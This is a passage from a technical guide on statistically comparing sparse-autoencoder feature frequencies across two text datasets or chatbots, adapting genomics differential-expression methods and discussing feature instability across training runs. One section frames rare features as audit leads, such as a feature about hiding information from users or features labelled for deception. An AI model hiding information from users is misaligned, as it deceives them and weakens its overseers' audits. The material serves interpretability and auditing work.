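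Even if the steroid affected none of the genes, about 34 of the 343 unshrunk intervals would exclude zero, so many of the 52 could be false. Simulations are stronger evidence for the flexible method than these counts. Its error was the lowest or nearly the lowest in all of them, including when 5% of the true effects were unusually large.

Other methods use priors with heavier tails, which allow a few very large effects. *Adaptive priors for estimating effect size with genomic data* lists two: ashr, which mixes a spike at zero with normal distributions of many widths, and apeglm, which uses a Cauchy distribution.

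Suppose a feature fires on 12 documents in A and none in B, which has a p-value of about 0.0005. With the normal prior from the earlier example and the exact probabilities of the counts, its estimated ratio is only 1.7. If the prior also allows 1% of features to have much larger differences, with a standard deviation of 3 instead of 0.5, this feature has about an even chance of belonging to that 1%, and its estimated ratio rises to about 6.6. The estimated ratio for the Norse mythology feature is about 1.2 with either prior. A heavy-tailed prior therefore seems better for features, since one dataset could easily contain a few that are almost absent from the other.

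### When the rare feature is the one that matters

In safety work, the feature that fires on three documents might be about hiding information from the user. A frequency of 0.3% means 3,000 such responses a day if the model gives a million responses a day. An auditor would want to know about this feature even if the evidence is weak.

A shrunk ratio of 1.1 does not mean the true difference is small. With 3 firings in 1,000 responses, the 95% interval for A's true frequency runs from 0.06% to 0.87%. With none in 1,000, B's could be as high as 0.37%. The two frequencies could be equal, or A's could be many times higher. DESeq2 has a separate test for whether a gene's change is smaller than a chosen limit, and genes with very few reads can't pass it even if their estimated change is zero. Similarly, an auditor can't conclude from a low rank that a rare feature is unchanged.

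Obscure items can also be real findings. Monroe and colleagues explain that "bankruptcy", which looked like noise in the abortion speeches, referred to a Democratic senator's proposed amendment to stop abortion clinic protesters from using bankruptcy to avoid fines. They object only to treating it as one of the words that best define the debate.

An auditor can reduce the evidence each feature needs by choosing which features to test before looking at the counts. For example, testing 50 features with labels about deception gives a Bonferroni threshold of 0.001, which a feature would pass if it fired on 11 documents in A and none in B. In a search through all 65,536 features, it would need 22 documents in A and none in B. Choosing features this way relies on their labels, which may be wrong or missing for the very features that matter. The auditor could also read the documents behind the rare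 features by hand, treating those features as leads rather than results.

### Filtering by frequency or collecting more data

Many researchers discard rare features. This can increase the power of the remaining tests, because the correction covers fewer tests. A feature that fires on fewer than 22 documents in total can't pass the Bonferroni threshold for the whole dictionary, so leaving it out doesn't lose a significant result.

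The filter must not use information about which dataset each document came from. Love and colleagues state more generally that the filter must be independent of the test statistic when the null hypothesis is true. DESeq2 meets this condition by filtering on each gene's average across all samples.

Suppose a researcher keeps only features that fire on at least 20 documents in dataset A. A feature with a true frequency of 1.5% in both datasets will fire on about 15 documents in each. It passes the filter about 12% of the time, when it happens to fire unusually often in A. The features that pass average about 22 documents in A but still 15 in dataset B, so the filter creates a difference of almost 50%. A filter on the total across both datasets doesn't favour either dataset.

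Even with a valid filter, the rarest features that pass will dominate the top of a ranking by ratio. If 5,000 features fire on exactly 20 documents each and none truly differs, about six will have at least 17 of those documents in A, a ratio of 5.7 or more. Monroe and colleagues suspect that this happened in a well-known list of baby names typical of highly educated parents. Names had to appear at least ten times to qualify, and the top names were so unusual that they probably appeared little more often than that. Filtering works better with shrinkage than without it.

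Neither method adds information about the rare feature, so if the feature matters, the researcher needs more data. Suppose its true frequency is 0.3% in chatbot A's responses and 0.1% in chatbot B's. With about 9,000 random responses from each chatbot, the expected difference is three standard errors. If prompts on a relevant topic make the feature fire ten times as often in both chatbots, about 900 responses from each are enough.

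The researcher should choose prompts by topic and give both chatbots the same ones. If the researcher instead selected responses because the feature fires on them, its frequency would be 100% for both chatbots. For existing collections of text, the researcher should use the same search terms to select documents from A and B.

Targeted prompts measure how often the feature fires on that topic, not how often ordinary users would encounter it. If the feature fires on 3% of A's targeted responses and such prompts make up 10% of ordinary use, then firings on these prompts occur in 0.3% of all responses. Without an estimate of that 10%, the researcher can report which chatbot shows more of the behaviour on these prompts, but not how common it is in practice.

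## Would the same features be found with new documents or another autoencoder?

A ranked list of features can change for three reasons. New documents change the measured differences. A different layer, pooling method, score or cut-off changes which differences rank highest. A new SAE changes the features themselves, even if it is trained on the same data with the same settings. Each needs its own check, because a feature that exists in only one SAE can still show the same difference on new documents run through that SAE.

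### Why the top differences shrink

Suppose 100 independent features in the running example each fire on about half of all documents, and each has a true difference of 5 percentage points between A and B. With 1,000 documents in each dataset, the standard error of each measured difference is 2.2 points. The measured differences scatter around 5, and the largest of the 100 is typically about 10.6. If the researcher collects 2,000 new documents, that feature's difference will be about 5 points on average.

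Selection bias exaggerates the top feature's difference. The feature ranks first partly because of its true difference and partly because of luck, and the luck doesn't carry over to new documents. A strict threshold makes the exaggeration worse. Each of these 100 features needs a measured gap of about 11 points to pass the Bonferroni threshold, which is more than twice its true gap. The features that pass do differ, but by less than the reported amount. Shrinkage reduces this exaggeration.

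Selecting and testing features on the same documents is a more serious mistake. Suppose none of the 65,536 features differ between the datasets, and a researcher keeps the 20 with the smallest p-values and corrects for 20 tests. The threshold is then 0.05/20, or 0.0025. The 20 smallest of 65,536 p-values will be around 0.0003 or lower, so all 20 features pass. If the researcher tested the same 20 features on new documents, an average of 0.05 of them would pass.

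Sample splitting avoids this by choosing features on one half of the documents and testing them on the other. All answers to the same prompt must go in the same half. Splitting reduces statistical power. If a single feature has a true difference of 10 points and fires on about half the documents, a test with a Bonferroni correction over the whole dictionary detects it about 32% of the time. With a split, the feature has to reach the top 20 in one half and then pass the test in the other, which happens only about 20% of the time.

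A researcher who only wants to know which features differ is better off testing all of them and correcting for multiple comparisons, as Carlson does. Splitting the data is more useful for estimating how large the differences are, and for steps that no correction formula covers, such as trying several pooling methods or asking a language model to write hypotheses.

### HypotheSAEs

Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, built a data split into HypotheSAEs, their method for finding properties of a text that predict an outcome, such as whether a headline attracts clicks. The method's SAE uses text embeddings, which represent a whole text as one list of numbers, so feature activations don't need to be pooled across tokens.

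1. Fit a regression that predicts the outcome from all the features, with a penalty on the total size of the coefficients. The penalty sets most coefficients to zero, and the method adjusts it until exactly 20 features remain.
2. Have GPT-4o write several labels for each feature, and keep the one that best predicts the feature's activity on 200 texts.
3. Have GPT-4o-mini mark which held-out texts have each described property. Fit a new regression on these marks and accept properties with a p-value below 0.0025.

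The penalty in step 1 tends to keep only one of several overlapping features, which avoids filling the list with near-duplicates. But if two features are almost equally good, the choice between them can depend on a few documents.

Movva and colleagues applied the method to news headlines, restaurant reviews and speeches in the US Congress. In each case 15 of the 20 properties passed, or 45 of 60 in total, compared with 24, 23 and 20 for three other methods. Correcting for 20 tests is enough here because the held-out texts weren't used to choose the features. The 15 properties that failed aren't necessarily false, since the regression tests whether each property adds information beyond the other 19.

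A property can pass the test and still be a weak predictor. The held-out sets contained between 4,400 and 12,000 texts, enough to detect small effects, and none of the 15 significant headline properties had an AUC above 0.58 by itself. All the headlines also came from one website, Upworthy, so the test doesn't show whether the results hold for headlines from other sites.

The held-out test checks the label instead of the feature, and a difference can get lost between the two. For an outcome between 0 and 1, let $S$ be the gap in the average outcome between texts where the feature fires and texts where it doesn't. Let $\hat S$ be the same gap for the property that the label describes. Movva and colleagues prove that

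$$|\hat S - S| \le \frac{1-\min(\text{precision},\ \text{recall})}{\min(q,\ \hat q)}$$

where precision and recall measure how well the label matches the feature, and $q$ and $\hat q$ are the shares of texts without the feature and without the property. If precision and recall are both 0.9 and both shares are 95%, the two gaps can differ by up to 0.105. A feature with a gap of 0.15 then guarantees a gap of only 0.045 for its label. With precision and recall of 0.8, it guarantees nothing.

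### Overlap between lists and intervals for ranks

Researchers can also measure how much the list changes by making a top-50 list from each half of the documents and computing the Jaccard index. This is the number of features on both lists divided by the number on at least one. If the lists share 30 features, the index is 30/70, or 0.43.

Another way to check whether new documents would give the same features is to rank the features again in each of 1,000 bootstrap samples of the documents. The middle 95% of a feature's ranks is its rank interval.

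Both measures can be misleading. In the example of 100 equally different features, the top feature is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 on new documents. But the bootstrap gives a rank interval of only about 1 to 35, because it resamples the same documents on which that feature happened to come first.

The Jaccard index can make results look less reproducible than they are. If 100 features differ equally between two datasets, top-20 lists from two new samples would share four features on average, for an index of about 0.11, even though all 100 differences are real. Low overlap may therefore just mean that many features differ by about the same amount. High overlap doesn't rule out a confound, because a formatting difference between the datasets will recur in every half of the data.

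### Changing the analysis

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured this kind of instability for circuits, the parts of a model responsible for a particular behaviour. To find a circuit, researchers estimate how much each connection between the model's components affects the model's output, average the estimates over many prompts, and keep the connections with the largest average effects.

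The study by Méloux and colleagues covered three simple language tasks and three small models. When they bootstrapped the prompts 100 times, the circuits had an average Jaccard index of 0.56, compared with 0.79 for newly generated datasets and 0.80 for paraphrased prompts. This order is odd, since two bootstrap samples should differ about as much as two new samples. The paraphrasing average also leaves out one of the tasks, so I would not read much into the ranking of the three averages.

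Changing the method had a larger effect. In one task, taking the median over prompts instead of the sum and replacing activations in a different way produced a circuit that shared only three connections with the reference circuit. The two circuits had 10 and 28 connections, so their Jaccard index was 0.09, while the maximum for circuits of those sizes is 0.36. Both reproduced the full model's answers about equally well, disagreeing with it on 20% and 19% of prompts.

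The exact numbers don't carry over to feature lists. Part of the instability comes from estimating causal effects, which a contrast doesn't do because it only reads activations. But a contrast also averages noisy scores and then applies a cut-off, which can turn small changes in scores into large changes in the list. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its average index is above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap samples. For top-50 lists, this would require two lists to share about 45 features on average, which is hard to reach when many scores are close to the cut-off.

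Three layers, three pooling methods and five scores already give 45 possible lists. Correcting for 65,536 features doesn't account for a researcher picking the most interesting list. It helps to choose one analysis in advance and then report which findings also hold in the others. Each layer has its own SAE, so feature numbers don't correspond across layers, and findings have to be compared by their labels or their activity on the same documents. *PhysSAE* (2026), which studies networks that solve physics equations, went further. It included its predictions, thresholds and scoring rules in the analysis code, and made a timestamped record of that code before any of the held-out networks were trained.

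### Training the autoencoder again

An SAE starts training from random weights set by a number called a seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in this seed. They paired the features of two SAEs one to one, choosing the pairing with the highest average cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. They did this once with encoder directions and once with decoder directions, and counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

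Only 30% of features were shared between SAEs trained with different seeds on Llama 3 8B, each with about 131,000 features. The figure was 42% for SAEs with 32,768 features on the much smaller Pythia 160M. Even with nine seeds, about 35% of the features in a Pythia SAE had no match in any of the other eight SAEs.

Other studies report very different numbers. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 features each on GPT-2. On average, a feature had a match in about 75% of the other SAEs, but a match required only similar decoder directions. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), about 64% of features were stable when the SAE kept 64 active features per token, 56% when it kept 128, and almost none when it kept 256. Paulo and Belrose also found less overlap between SAEs with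 more features or more active features per token, and more overlap after longer training.

If 30% applied to the features at the top of a contrast, another SAE would contain matches for about six of the top 20. But that rate may not apply to them, because the score affects which features reach the top. *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) reports that the rarest features in one SAE had an average similarity of 0.51 to their partners in another, compared with 0.96 for the most common. Ranking by frequency ratio favours rare features, which are both poorly measured and unlikely to reappear in another SAE.

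### Splitting and absorption

The difference between two datasets doesn't disappear when a researcher trains another SAE, but the new SAE may divide it among its features differently.

In feature splitting, several narrower features replace one broad feature. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes an SAE with one feature for words starting with a lowercase "l" and another for words starting with a capital "L". Splitting is harmless if the researcher notices it.

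Feature absorption is harder to notice. In an SAE for Gemma 2 2B, Chanin and colleagues found a feature that seemed to represent "starts with S" but didn't fire on the word "short". A separate feature for "short" fired instead and also carried the first-letter information.

Training encourages absorption. Suppose the model represents "starts with S" and "short" as perpendicular unit vectors $u$ and $v$, so its activation on the word "short" is $u+v$. Two separate features would each need an activation of 1, for a total of 2. A single feature with direction $(u+v)/\sqrt2$ can reconstruct the same vector with an activation of $\sqrt2 \approx 1.41$. Both reconstructions are perfect, but the second has a lower sparsity penalty and needs one active feature instead of two. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones.

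Feature splitting and absorption can both distort a comparison between datasets A and B. Suppose 200 of A's 1,000 documents and 100 of B's contain one warning each. An SAE might have one feature for all warnings or split them evenly among ten features by topic. A "consult a doctor" feature might instead absorb the medical warnings, which make up 150 of A's warnings but only 10 of B's.

| Feature | Fires in A | Fires in B | Difference (points) | Difference in standard errors |
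|---|---|---|---|---|
| All warnings | 200 | 100 | +10 | 6.3 |
| Each of ten split features | 20 | 10 | +1 | 1.8 |
| General warnings, after absorption | 50 | 90 | −4 | −3.5 |
| "Consult a doctor" | 150 | 10 | +14 | 11.9 |

After splitting, each feature's difference is far below the Bonferroni threshold of 4.9 standard errors, so the contrast would probably miss it. With 10,000 documents in each dataset, most of the ten features would pass the threshold, and one difference would look like about eight findings. After absorption, someone who looked only at the general feature would wrongly conclude that B contains more warnings.

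### Does a feature need to be consistent?

Song and colleagues argue that researchers should routinely measure how consistent features are across training runs. If every run produces different features, other researchers can't easily reproduce a finding, and someone has to label the features again. They also think pessimism about consistency has gone too far. With TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of active features per token, they reached an average similarity of 0.80 between matched features on Pythia 160M.

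The 0.80 from Song and colleagues is an average, while the 42% from Paulo and Belrose is the share of features above a threshold, so the two aren't directly comparable. The SAEs also differed in size and in which part of the model they covered. Song and colleagues chose the settings that gave the highest consistency, so 0.80 shows what is achievable rather than what a typical published SAE would reach. The two teams' findings conflict on which design is more stable, with Paulo and Belrose finding more overlap when they used older SAEs that penalise total activation than when they used TopK.

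The main reply is that unmatched features can still be useful. One feature in Paulo and Belrose's study responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. It had a similarity of only 0.10 to its partner in the other SAE, yet its label predicted its activity well, scoring 0.865 out of 1. Paulo and Belrose regard an SAE as a useful way to divide up a model's activations, with no guarantee that it lists the features the model "truly" uses.

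An experiment by Song and colleagues also shows that features can be accurate even when they differ between training runs. They created artificial data from 80 known features and trained SAEs with 160. The learned features had an average similarity of 0.95 to the true ones, but only 0.77 to those from another run. With twice as many features as necessary, the SAEs had several good ways to represent the same thing.

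How much consistency matters depends on the claim. If a label describes a difference between two datasets and the difference holds up on held-out texts, it doesn't much matter whether another SAE would have suggested it. Peng and colleagues defend SAEs mainly for this kind of discovery. But calling something "the model's feature for warnings" is a claim about the model, which is hard to defend if the feature appears in only one of five SAEs. Inconsistency also weakens negative results in both cases, since a single SAE may lack a feature that would reveal a difference.

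### Partly random dictionaries

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, asked how much of an SAE's performance depends on learning the right directions. They compared ordinary SAEs with versions in which the encoder or decoder kept its random starting weights while the rest trained normally. In another version, each decoder direction could train but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

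The table gives results for one type of SAE on Gemma 2 2B. Explained variance measures how well the SAE reconstructs activations. For the single-feature test, the researchers contrasted texts with and without a concept, picked the feature whose mean activation differed most, and used it to classify texts. Guessing would score 0.50 on this test. Causal editing tests whether changing features can alter one fact about a subject without altering others.

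| SAE | Explained variance | Single-feature accuracy | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder close to random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Labels for the SAE with a decoder close to its random initialization were nearly as accurate as labels for the trained SAE (0.88 versus 0.90).

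Korznikov and colleagues' claim that their baselines match trained SAEs is somewhat too strong. No single baseline comes close on every measure. The trained SAE was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons of single-feature accuracy and 20 of 30 comparisons of causal editing. With only three seeds per version, the remaining comparisons are weak evidence that the versions are equally good. A similarity of 0.8 also leaves plenty of room to learn, because a direction can turn up to 37 degrees from its starting point and reach a similarity of 0.6 with a concept that was perpendicular to that starting point.

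Still, the single-feature results show that searching tens of thousands of features finds one that separates the texts fairly well, even with a random encoder. That feature would probably separate new documents too, because the encoder always responds to the same text in the same way. Good separation on held-out documents and a sensible label are therefore not enough to show that the SAE has found one of the model's own concepts.

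### Repeating the contrast

The most direct remedy is to train several SAEs with different seeds and run the same contrast on each. Korznikov and colleagues trained each of their SAEs, for models of 2 to 8 billion parameters, in about 12 hours on one graphics processor, so this is practical for small models. For each top feature, the researcher finds the most similar decoder direction in every other SAE, then checks on held-out documents whether the matching feature's difference between A and B has the same sign. A result such as "higher in A in four of five SAEs" is much more informative than a feature's rank in one SAE.

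A similarity of 0.7 is far above chance. Among 65,536 random directions in Llama 3.3 70B's 8,192 dimensions, the closest to a given feature would typically have a similarity of about 0.05. Features with more similar decoder vectors also tend to have more similar meanings. Song and colleagues had a language model rate the similarity of matched features' labels out of 10, and the average rose from 1.7 for pairs with the least similar decoder vectors to 8.3 for those with the most similar.

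But matching features by direction can miss some that behave alike. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) describes a feature whose matches in two other runs had similarities of only 0.65 and 0.79, although all three responded most strongly to the same pattern of text. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) proves that two features can have identical decoder directions and never fire together, or perpendicular directions and always fire together. A contrast depends on when features fire, so it makes sense to compare their activations on the same documents as well.

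Both kinds of one-to-one matching fail when a feature splits into several. Suvorikova and colleagues show that if the parts never fire together, the activation similarity between the original feature and a part is the square root of that part's share of the original's squared activation. For ten equal parts, this is √0.1, or about 0.32. With a threshold of 0.7, the original feature would be classified as missing, even though the ten parts together reproduce it exactly. Their method can match one feature to several others and estimates how much of it each one accounts for.

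Testing groups of related features is a simpler way to deal with splitting. If the researcher counts a document whenever any of the ten warning features fires, the counts are again 200 and 100, and the difference is 6.3 standard errors. Grouping the "consult a doctor" feature with the general one fixes the absorption example in the same way. The researcher can group features by decoder similarity or by whether they fire in similar contexts, but has to do so without using the labels A and B. Groups that are too broad can hide differences, for example if they combine warnings, which are more common in A, with general advice, which is more common in B.

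Gerasimov and colleagues found some evidence that groups of features are more reproducible than single features. The unstable features in their SAEs rarely reappeared individually, but together they covered much the same set of directions in every run. SAEs trained with different seeds seem to divide the same region of the model's activations in different ways.

Many researchers have only one published SAE and can't train more, but they may still be able to guess which features are stable. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* used six statistics from a single training run to predict stability with an AUC of 0.87, compared with 0.61 for firing frequency alone.

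Another option is to make the SAE itself more stable. *Aligned Training* (2026) does this by tying each feature's encoder direction to its decoder direction during training. Gerasimov and colleagues instead pooled features from many SAEs, built a new SAE from those that reappeared most often, and trained it briefly. It reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary SAE. But the features that reappear least often also tend to fire rarely, so this procedure may discard one that an auditor needs, such as a feature that fires on three worrying documents.

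## How would a differential expression analysis treat a feature comparison?

Biologists use one procedure, differential expression analysis, to handle dependent samples, unequal sequencing depth, batch effects and rare genes, which they face in almost every experiment. Standard software takes a table of counts, with a row for each gene and a column for each sample, and returns a ranked list of genes with effect sizes and p-values. A table of SAE features by documents has the same layout, so a researcher could probably run the same software on it. The validity of the output would depend mostly on what the researcher treats as a sample and what they treat as a count.

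### Translating the terms

| Genomics | Feature comparison | Where the match is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Gene | SAE feature | Another SAE has different features |
| Biological sample, such as a patient | Source, such as a website or prompt (a document only if documents are independent) | The right unit depends on the claim |
| Single cell from a patient | Document from a source | Fairly close |
| Read count | Number of documents or tokens on which the feature fires | Activation strength is not a count |
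| Sequencing depth | Number of tokens | Under maximum pooling, firing does not rise in proportion to length |
| Batch | Origin of the data, such as a template or export tool | Researchers can rewrite a text in another template |
| Gene set | Group of related features | No established catalogue exists |

The second row is the easiest to get wrong, because the software treats every column as an independent sample. With 1,000 columns from 20 websites, it will compute p-values as if all 1,000 were independent.

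### One feature through the workflow

In an earlier example, a feature for rhetorical questions fired on 300 of A's 1,000 documents and 200 of B's. Suppose that A's documents come from 20 websites, with 50 documents each, and B's come from 20 other websites. For this feature, two documents from the same website have a correlation of 0.1. The analysis has nine steps, each of which requires a decision.

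1. Design: what should the claim cover? If it covers two kinds of website, each website is one observation, and both datasets need a similar mix of formats.
2. Aggregation: how should the documents of a website become one number? Counting the documents on which the feature fires gives an average of 15 out of 50 in A and 10 out of 50 in B. This is the pseudobulk approach.
3. Filtering: which features are too rare to test? The rule must ignore which dataset each website belongs to.
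4. Normalisation: do the websites differ in text length? If so, the model needs an exposure term or size factor.
5. Model: what distribution do the counts follow, and which columns does the design matrix need besides the dataset?
6. Test: is the question whether the difference is zero, or whether it is larger than some minimum?
7. Correction: Benjamini–Hochberg or something stricter? Either way, it has to cover every feature tested.
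8. Diagnostics: do the p-values and effect sizes look as they should, and what happens when the researcher shuffles the websites between A and B?
9. Replication: does the difference hold on new websites, and does another SAE have a matching feature?

Treating the documents as independent gives a difference of 5.2 standard errors. The design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.1 = 5.9, so the true standard error is about 2.4 times as large. The difference is therefore only 2.1 standard errors, with a p-value of about 0.03. If none of the 65,536 features differed, about 2,100 of them would have a p-value that low.

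The difference in this feature would be reasonable evidence if it were the only feature chosen in advance for testing, but it is too weak in a screen of the whole dictionary. For a difference of this size to reach the Bonferroni threshold, A and B would each need about 115 websites with 50 documents each, or 1,000 websites with one document each. The second option would require no more documents than the original total.

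The number of websites can also determine the filter in step 3. The main purpose of such a filter is to leave out genes that can't reach significance (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *edgeR v4*). With 20 websites on each side, a feature that appears on 15 or fewer of the 40 websites can't pass the Bonferroni threshold in a permutation test that moves whole websites. Even if all 15 are in A, the two-sided p-value is 0.00000077, just above the threshold. This holds regardless of how many documents the feature fires on within those websites.

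### Models for counts

The two most popular packages, edgeR and DESeq2, both start from two kinds of variation. A gene's true activity differs from one patient to the next, and sequencing then captures a random selection of the RNA fragments. If the true activity follows a gamma distribution and the selection adds Poisson noise, the resulting counts follow a negative binomial distribution. The mean count of gene $g$ in sample $i$ is

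$$\log \mu_{gi} = x_i^{T}\beta_g + \log L_i$$

where $L_i$ is the sample's adjusted sequencing depth, $x_i$ is its row of the design matrix, and $\beta_g$ contains the log fold change. The variance divided by the squared mean is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(y_{gi})}{\mu_{gi}^2} = \frac{1}{\mu_{gi}} + \phi_g$$

where $\phi_g$ is the dispersion. With a dispersion of 0.04, a gene with an average of 5 reads varies by 49% from sample to sample, and one with 500 reads varies by 20%. Sequencing more deeply reduces only the first term, just as adding documents from the same websites leaves the variation between websites in place.

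DESeq2 and edgeR handle the dispersion differently. DESeq2 shrinks each gene's estimate towards a curve, then treats the result as known when it divides the log fold change by its standard error. The current version of edgeR uses one common $\phi$ and gives each gene an additional factor $\sigma_g^2$, so the variance is $\sigma_g^2(\mu+\phi\mu^2)$. It shrinks the estimates of $\sigma_g^2$ as limma does, and its test allows for the uncertainty in them. Chen and colleagues recommend this version because it controls false positives more reliably in small experiments. It takes about 30 seconds on a laptop to run a simple comparison of 1,000 samples and 10,000 genes.

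Firing counts have an upper limit, here 50 documents per website, which the beta-binomial model takes into account. Each website has its own firing probability, drawn from a beta distribution with mean $p$, and the number of its $n$ documents on which the feature fires has variance

$$\mathrm{Var}(k) = n\,p(1-p)\,\bigl[1+(n-1)\rho\bigr]$$

The last bracket is the design effect. For rhetorical questions, the counts in A have a mean of 15 and a standard deviation of 7.9, and those in B have a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 6.9.

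The choice between the two models matters mainly for common features. If a feature fires on an average of 45 of 50 documents, the beta-binomial variance is about 27, but a plain negative binomial can't have a variance below its mean of 45, so using it would overstate the noise and miss real differences. Counting the tokens on which a feature fires avoids most of this problem, because most features fire on far fewer than all the tokens of a website with 25,000. The negative binomial model then seems reasonable, with the number of tokens as $L_i$.

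The use of edgeR most similar to comparing document counts is the analysis of DNA methylation. Cells attach chemical tags called methyl groups to their DNA, and biologists count the reads with and without a tag at each site. Chen and colleagues describe how edgeR treats each pair of counts as a unit and compares the ratio of the two counts between groups. A researcher could use the same format for the number of documents in which a feature fires and the number in which it doesn't.

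### Models for activation strength

Other researchers take logarithms and use methods for normally distributed data. The difficulty is that the logarithm of a small count is much noisier than the logarithm of a large one. Law, Chen and colleagues (2014), in *voom*, solve this by giving each observation a weight:

1. Divide each count by its sample's depth, take the logarithm, and fit a linear model to each gene.
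2. Plot each gene's remaining standard deviation against its average log count, and draw a smooth curve through the points.
3. Use the curve to predict the standard deviation of each observation from the count that the model expects there.
4. Weight the observation by one over the square of that prediction, and pass the weighted data to limma.

Law and colleagues tested the method on simulated negative binomial counts, which should have favoured the count-based packages. Each group had three samples, and none of the 10,000 genes truly differed between groups. The weighted version and a simpler unweighted one both controlled false positives well, while none of the count-based methods did so very accurately. The weights helped most when samples differed in sequencing depth, in this case by a factor of ten.

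Mean activations have a similar problem if one website supplies 50,000 tokens and another 5,000. The average from the larger website is more precise and should get more weight. The researcher would need to predict that precision from the number of tokens, because the size of a mean activation doesn't indicate how many tokens were averaged. If all websites supply the same amount of text, the simpler version is probably enough.

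Neither version deals well with a feature that is zero on most documents. Two-part models, which biologists use for single cells, separate the question of whether a value is above zero from the question of how large it is. For a feature, the first part models the probability of firing and the second models the logarithm of the activation on documents where it fires:

$$P(y>0)=\pi, \qquad \log y \mid y>0 \;\sim\; N(\mu, s^2)$$

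Suppose the rhetorical-question feature has an average activation of 2 on the 300 documents in A where it fires and 3 on the 200 in B. The mean over all documents is 0.6 in both datasets, so a comparison of means finds no difference. A two-part model can detect that the feature fires on more documents in A and fires more strongly in B. Adding up the evidence from the two parts gives a single test, but the two differences are more informative separately. Both parts need to account for websites. If a feature fires on only three documents, the part that models activation strength has almost no data.

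### Testing for a large enough difference

With enough data, nearly every feature will show a statistically significant difference. Love and colleagues argue that a difference of exactly zero is implausible for many genes because the processes in a cell are interconnected. An exact zero is just as implausible when comparing features across two collections of text. In biology, the cost of samples often limits how much data is collected, but a researcher comparing features can generate 100,000 responses in an afternoon.

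A common solution is to keep features that are both significant and above a minimum difference. Jiang and colleagues use a minimum difference of 0.03, but no significance test. *From reads to genes to pathways* explains that combining the two cut-offs works poorly because it favours genes with low counts, whose measured differences are more often large by chance, and because it doesn't keep the false discovery rate at the stated level.

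TREAT, a method that McCarthy and Smyth (2009) introduced in *Testing significance relative to a fold-change threshold is a TREAT*, builds the minimum into the test. If the measured difference is $x$ with standard error $s$, and the minimum is $e$, the p-value is

$$p(e) = 1-F\!\left(\frac{|x|-e}{s}\right) + 1-F\!\left(\frac{|x|+e}{s}\right)$$

where $F$ is the cumulative distribution function of the t distribution. When $e$ is zero, this is an ordinary two-sided t-test.

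An earlier example compared firing frequencies of 12.0% and 11.5% in 100,000 documents per dataset, which gave a p-value of about 0.0005. With a minimum difference of 2 percentage points, the p-value is practically 1. For rhetorical questions, with a minimum of 5 points, the p-value is about 0.005 if the documents are independent and 0.14 if the websites are the observations. The researcher has to choose the minimum before seeing the results, ideally based on what would matter in practice, such as how often users would notice a change.

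*Topconfects* ranks genes by the largest difference that each one significantly exceeds, so the analyst doesn't have to choose a single minimum difference. For rhetorical questions, before any correction for multiple tests, that difference would be about 7 points if the documents were independent and about 2 if they came from 20 websites. This seems a good way to order a feature list, because a feature needs both a large difference and a precise estimate to rank high.

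### Gene sets and groups of features

Biologists often test sets of genes that take part in the same process, since many small changes in one direction can be convincing together. They use a self-contained test to check whether the genes in the set differ in expression between conditions, and a competitive test to check whether they differ more than the genes outside the set.

The competitive test called camera compares the average test statistic of the $m$ genes in a set, $\bar z_G$, with the average of the others. In the form that *A comparative study of topology-based pathway enrichment analysis methods* gives, with $P$ genes in total, the statistic is

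$$\frac{\bar z_G-\bar z_{\text{rest}}}{s\,\sqrt{\mathrm{VIF}/m+1/(P-m)}}, \qquad \mathrm{VIF}=1+(m-1)\bar\rho$$

where $s$ is the pooled standard deviation of the statistics and $\bar\rho$ is the average correlation between genes in the set. The variance inflation factor (VIF) is the design effect again, with related genes in place of related documents.

This would help with feature splitting. In an earlier example, an SAE divided warnings among ten features, each with a difference of 1.8 standard errors. If the other features average zero, the combined difference is about 5.8 standard errors when the ten features' statistics are uncorrelated, 4.2 when their average correlation is 0.1, and 2.5 when it is 0.5. Combining features therefore works well when they fire on different documents, because their correlations are near zero, but adds little over a single feature when they are near-copies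 that fire on the same documents.

Methods that ignore these correlations can produce far too many false positives. *A Comparison of Gene Set Analysis Methods* applied 16 methods to 42 datasets with shuffled labels, 50 times each. At a significance level of 1%, four competitive methods flagged many times more sets than they should have, and the worst flagged about 38 times as many. Camera flagged 0.47%. In *Recurrent functional misinterpretation of RNA-seq data caused by sample-specific gene length bias*, another method flagged both a true and a false gene set in each of seven datasets. Camera removed the false set in all seven but also missed the true one in two.

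According to *RNA-seq analysis is easy as 1-2-3 with limma, Glimma and edgeR*, camera uses a correlation of 0.01 by default, unless the user chooses to estimate it. That value is probably far too low for features grouped because they have similar labels.

A competitive test also helps protect against a confound that raises nearly every feature, such as longer documents in A, because it subtracts the average of the other features. The protection is partial because document length affects rare and common features by different amounts.

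### Two diagnostic plots

The first plot is a histogram of all the p-values. If no feature differs, the p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1, so each bar of width 0.05 contains about 3,277 of the 65,536 features. Real differences add a peak near zero. If the bars on the right average 3,000, roughly 60,000 features (20 × 3,000) are null, and the other 5,500 or so differ.

*p-Value Histograms* (Breheny, Stromberg and Lambert, 2018) shows how to interpret other shapes. In one simulation, 20% of 10,000 genes differed, but each group had only four observations. The histogram rose visibly near zero, yet the researchers couldn't flag any genes even at a false discovery rate of 30%. With ten observations per group, they could flag 504 at 5%. A researcher who sees such a rise with four websites per dataset should collect more websites before concluding that nothing differs.

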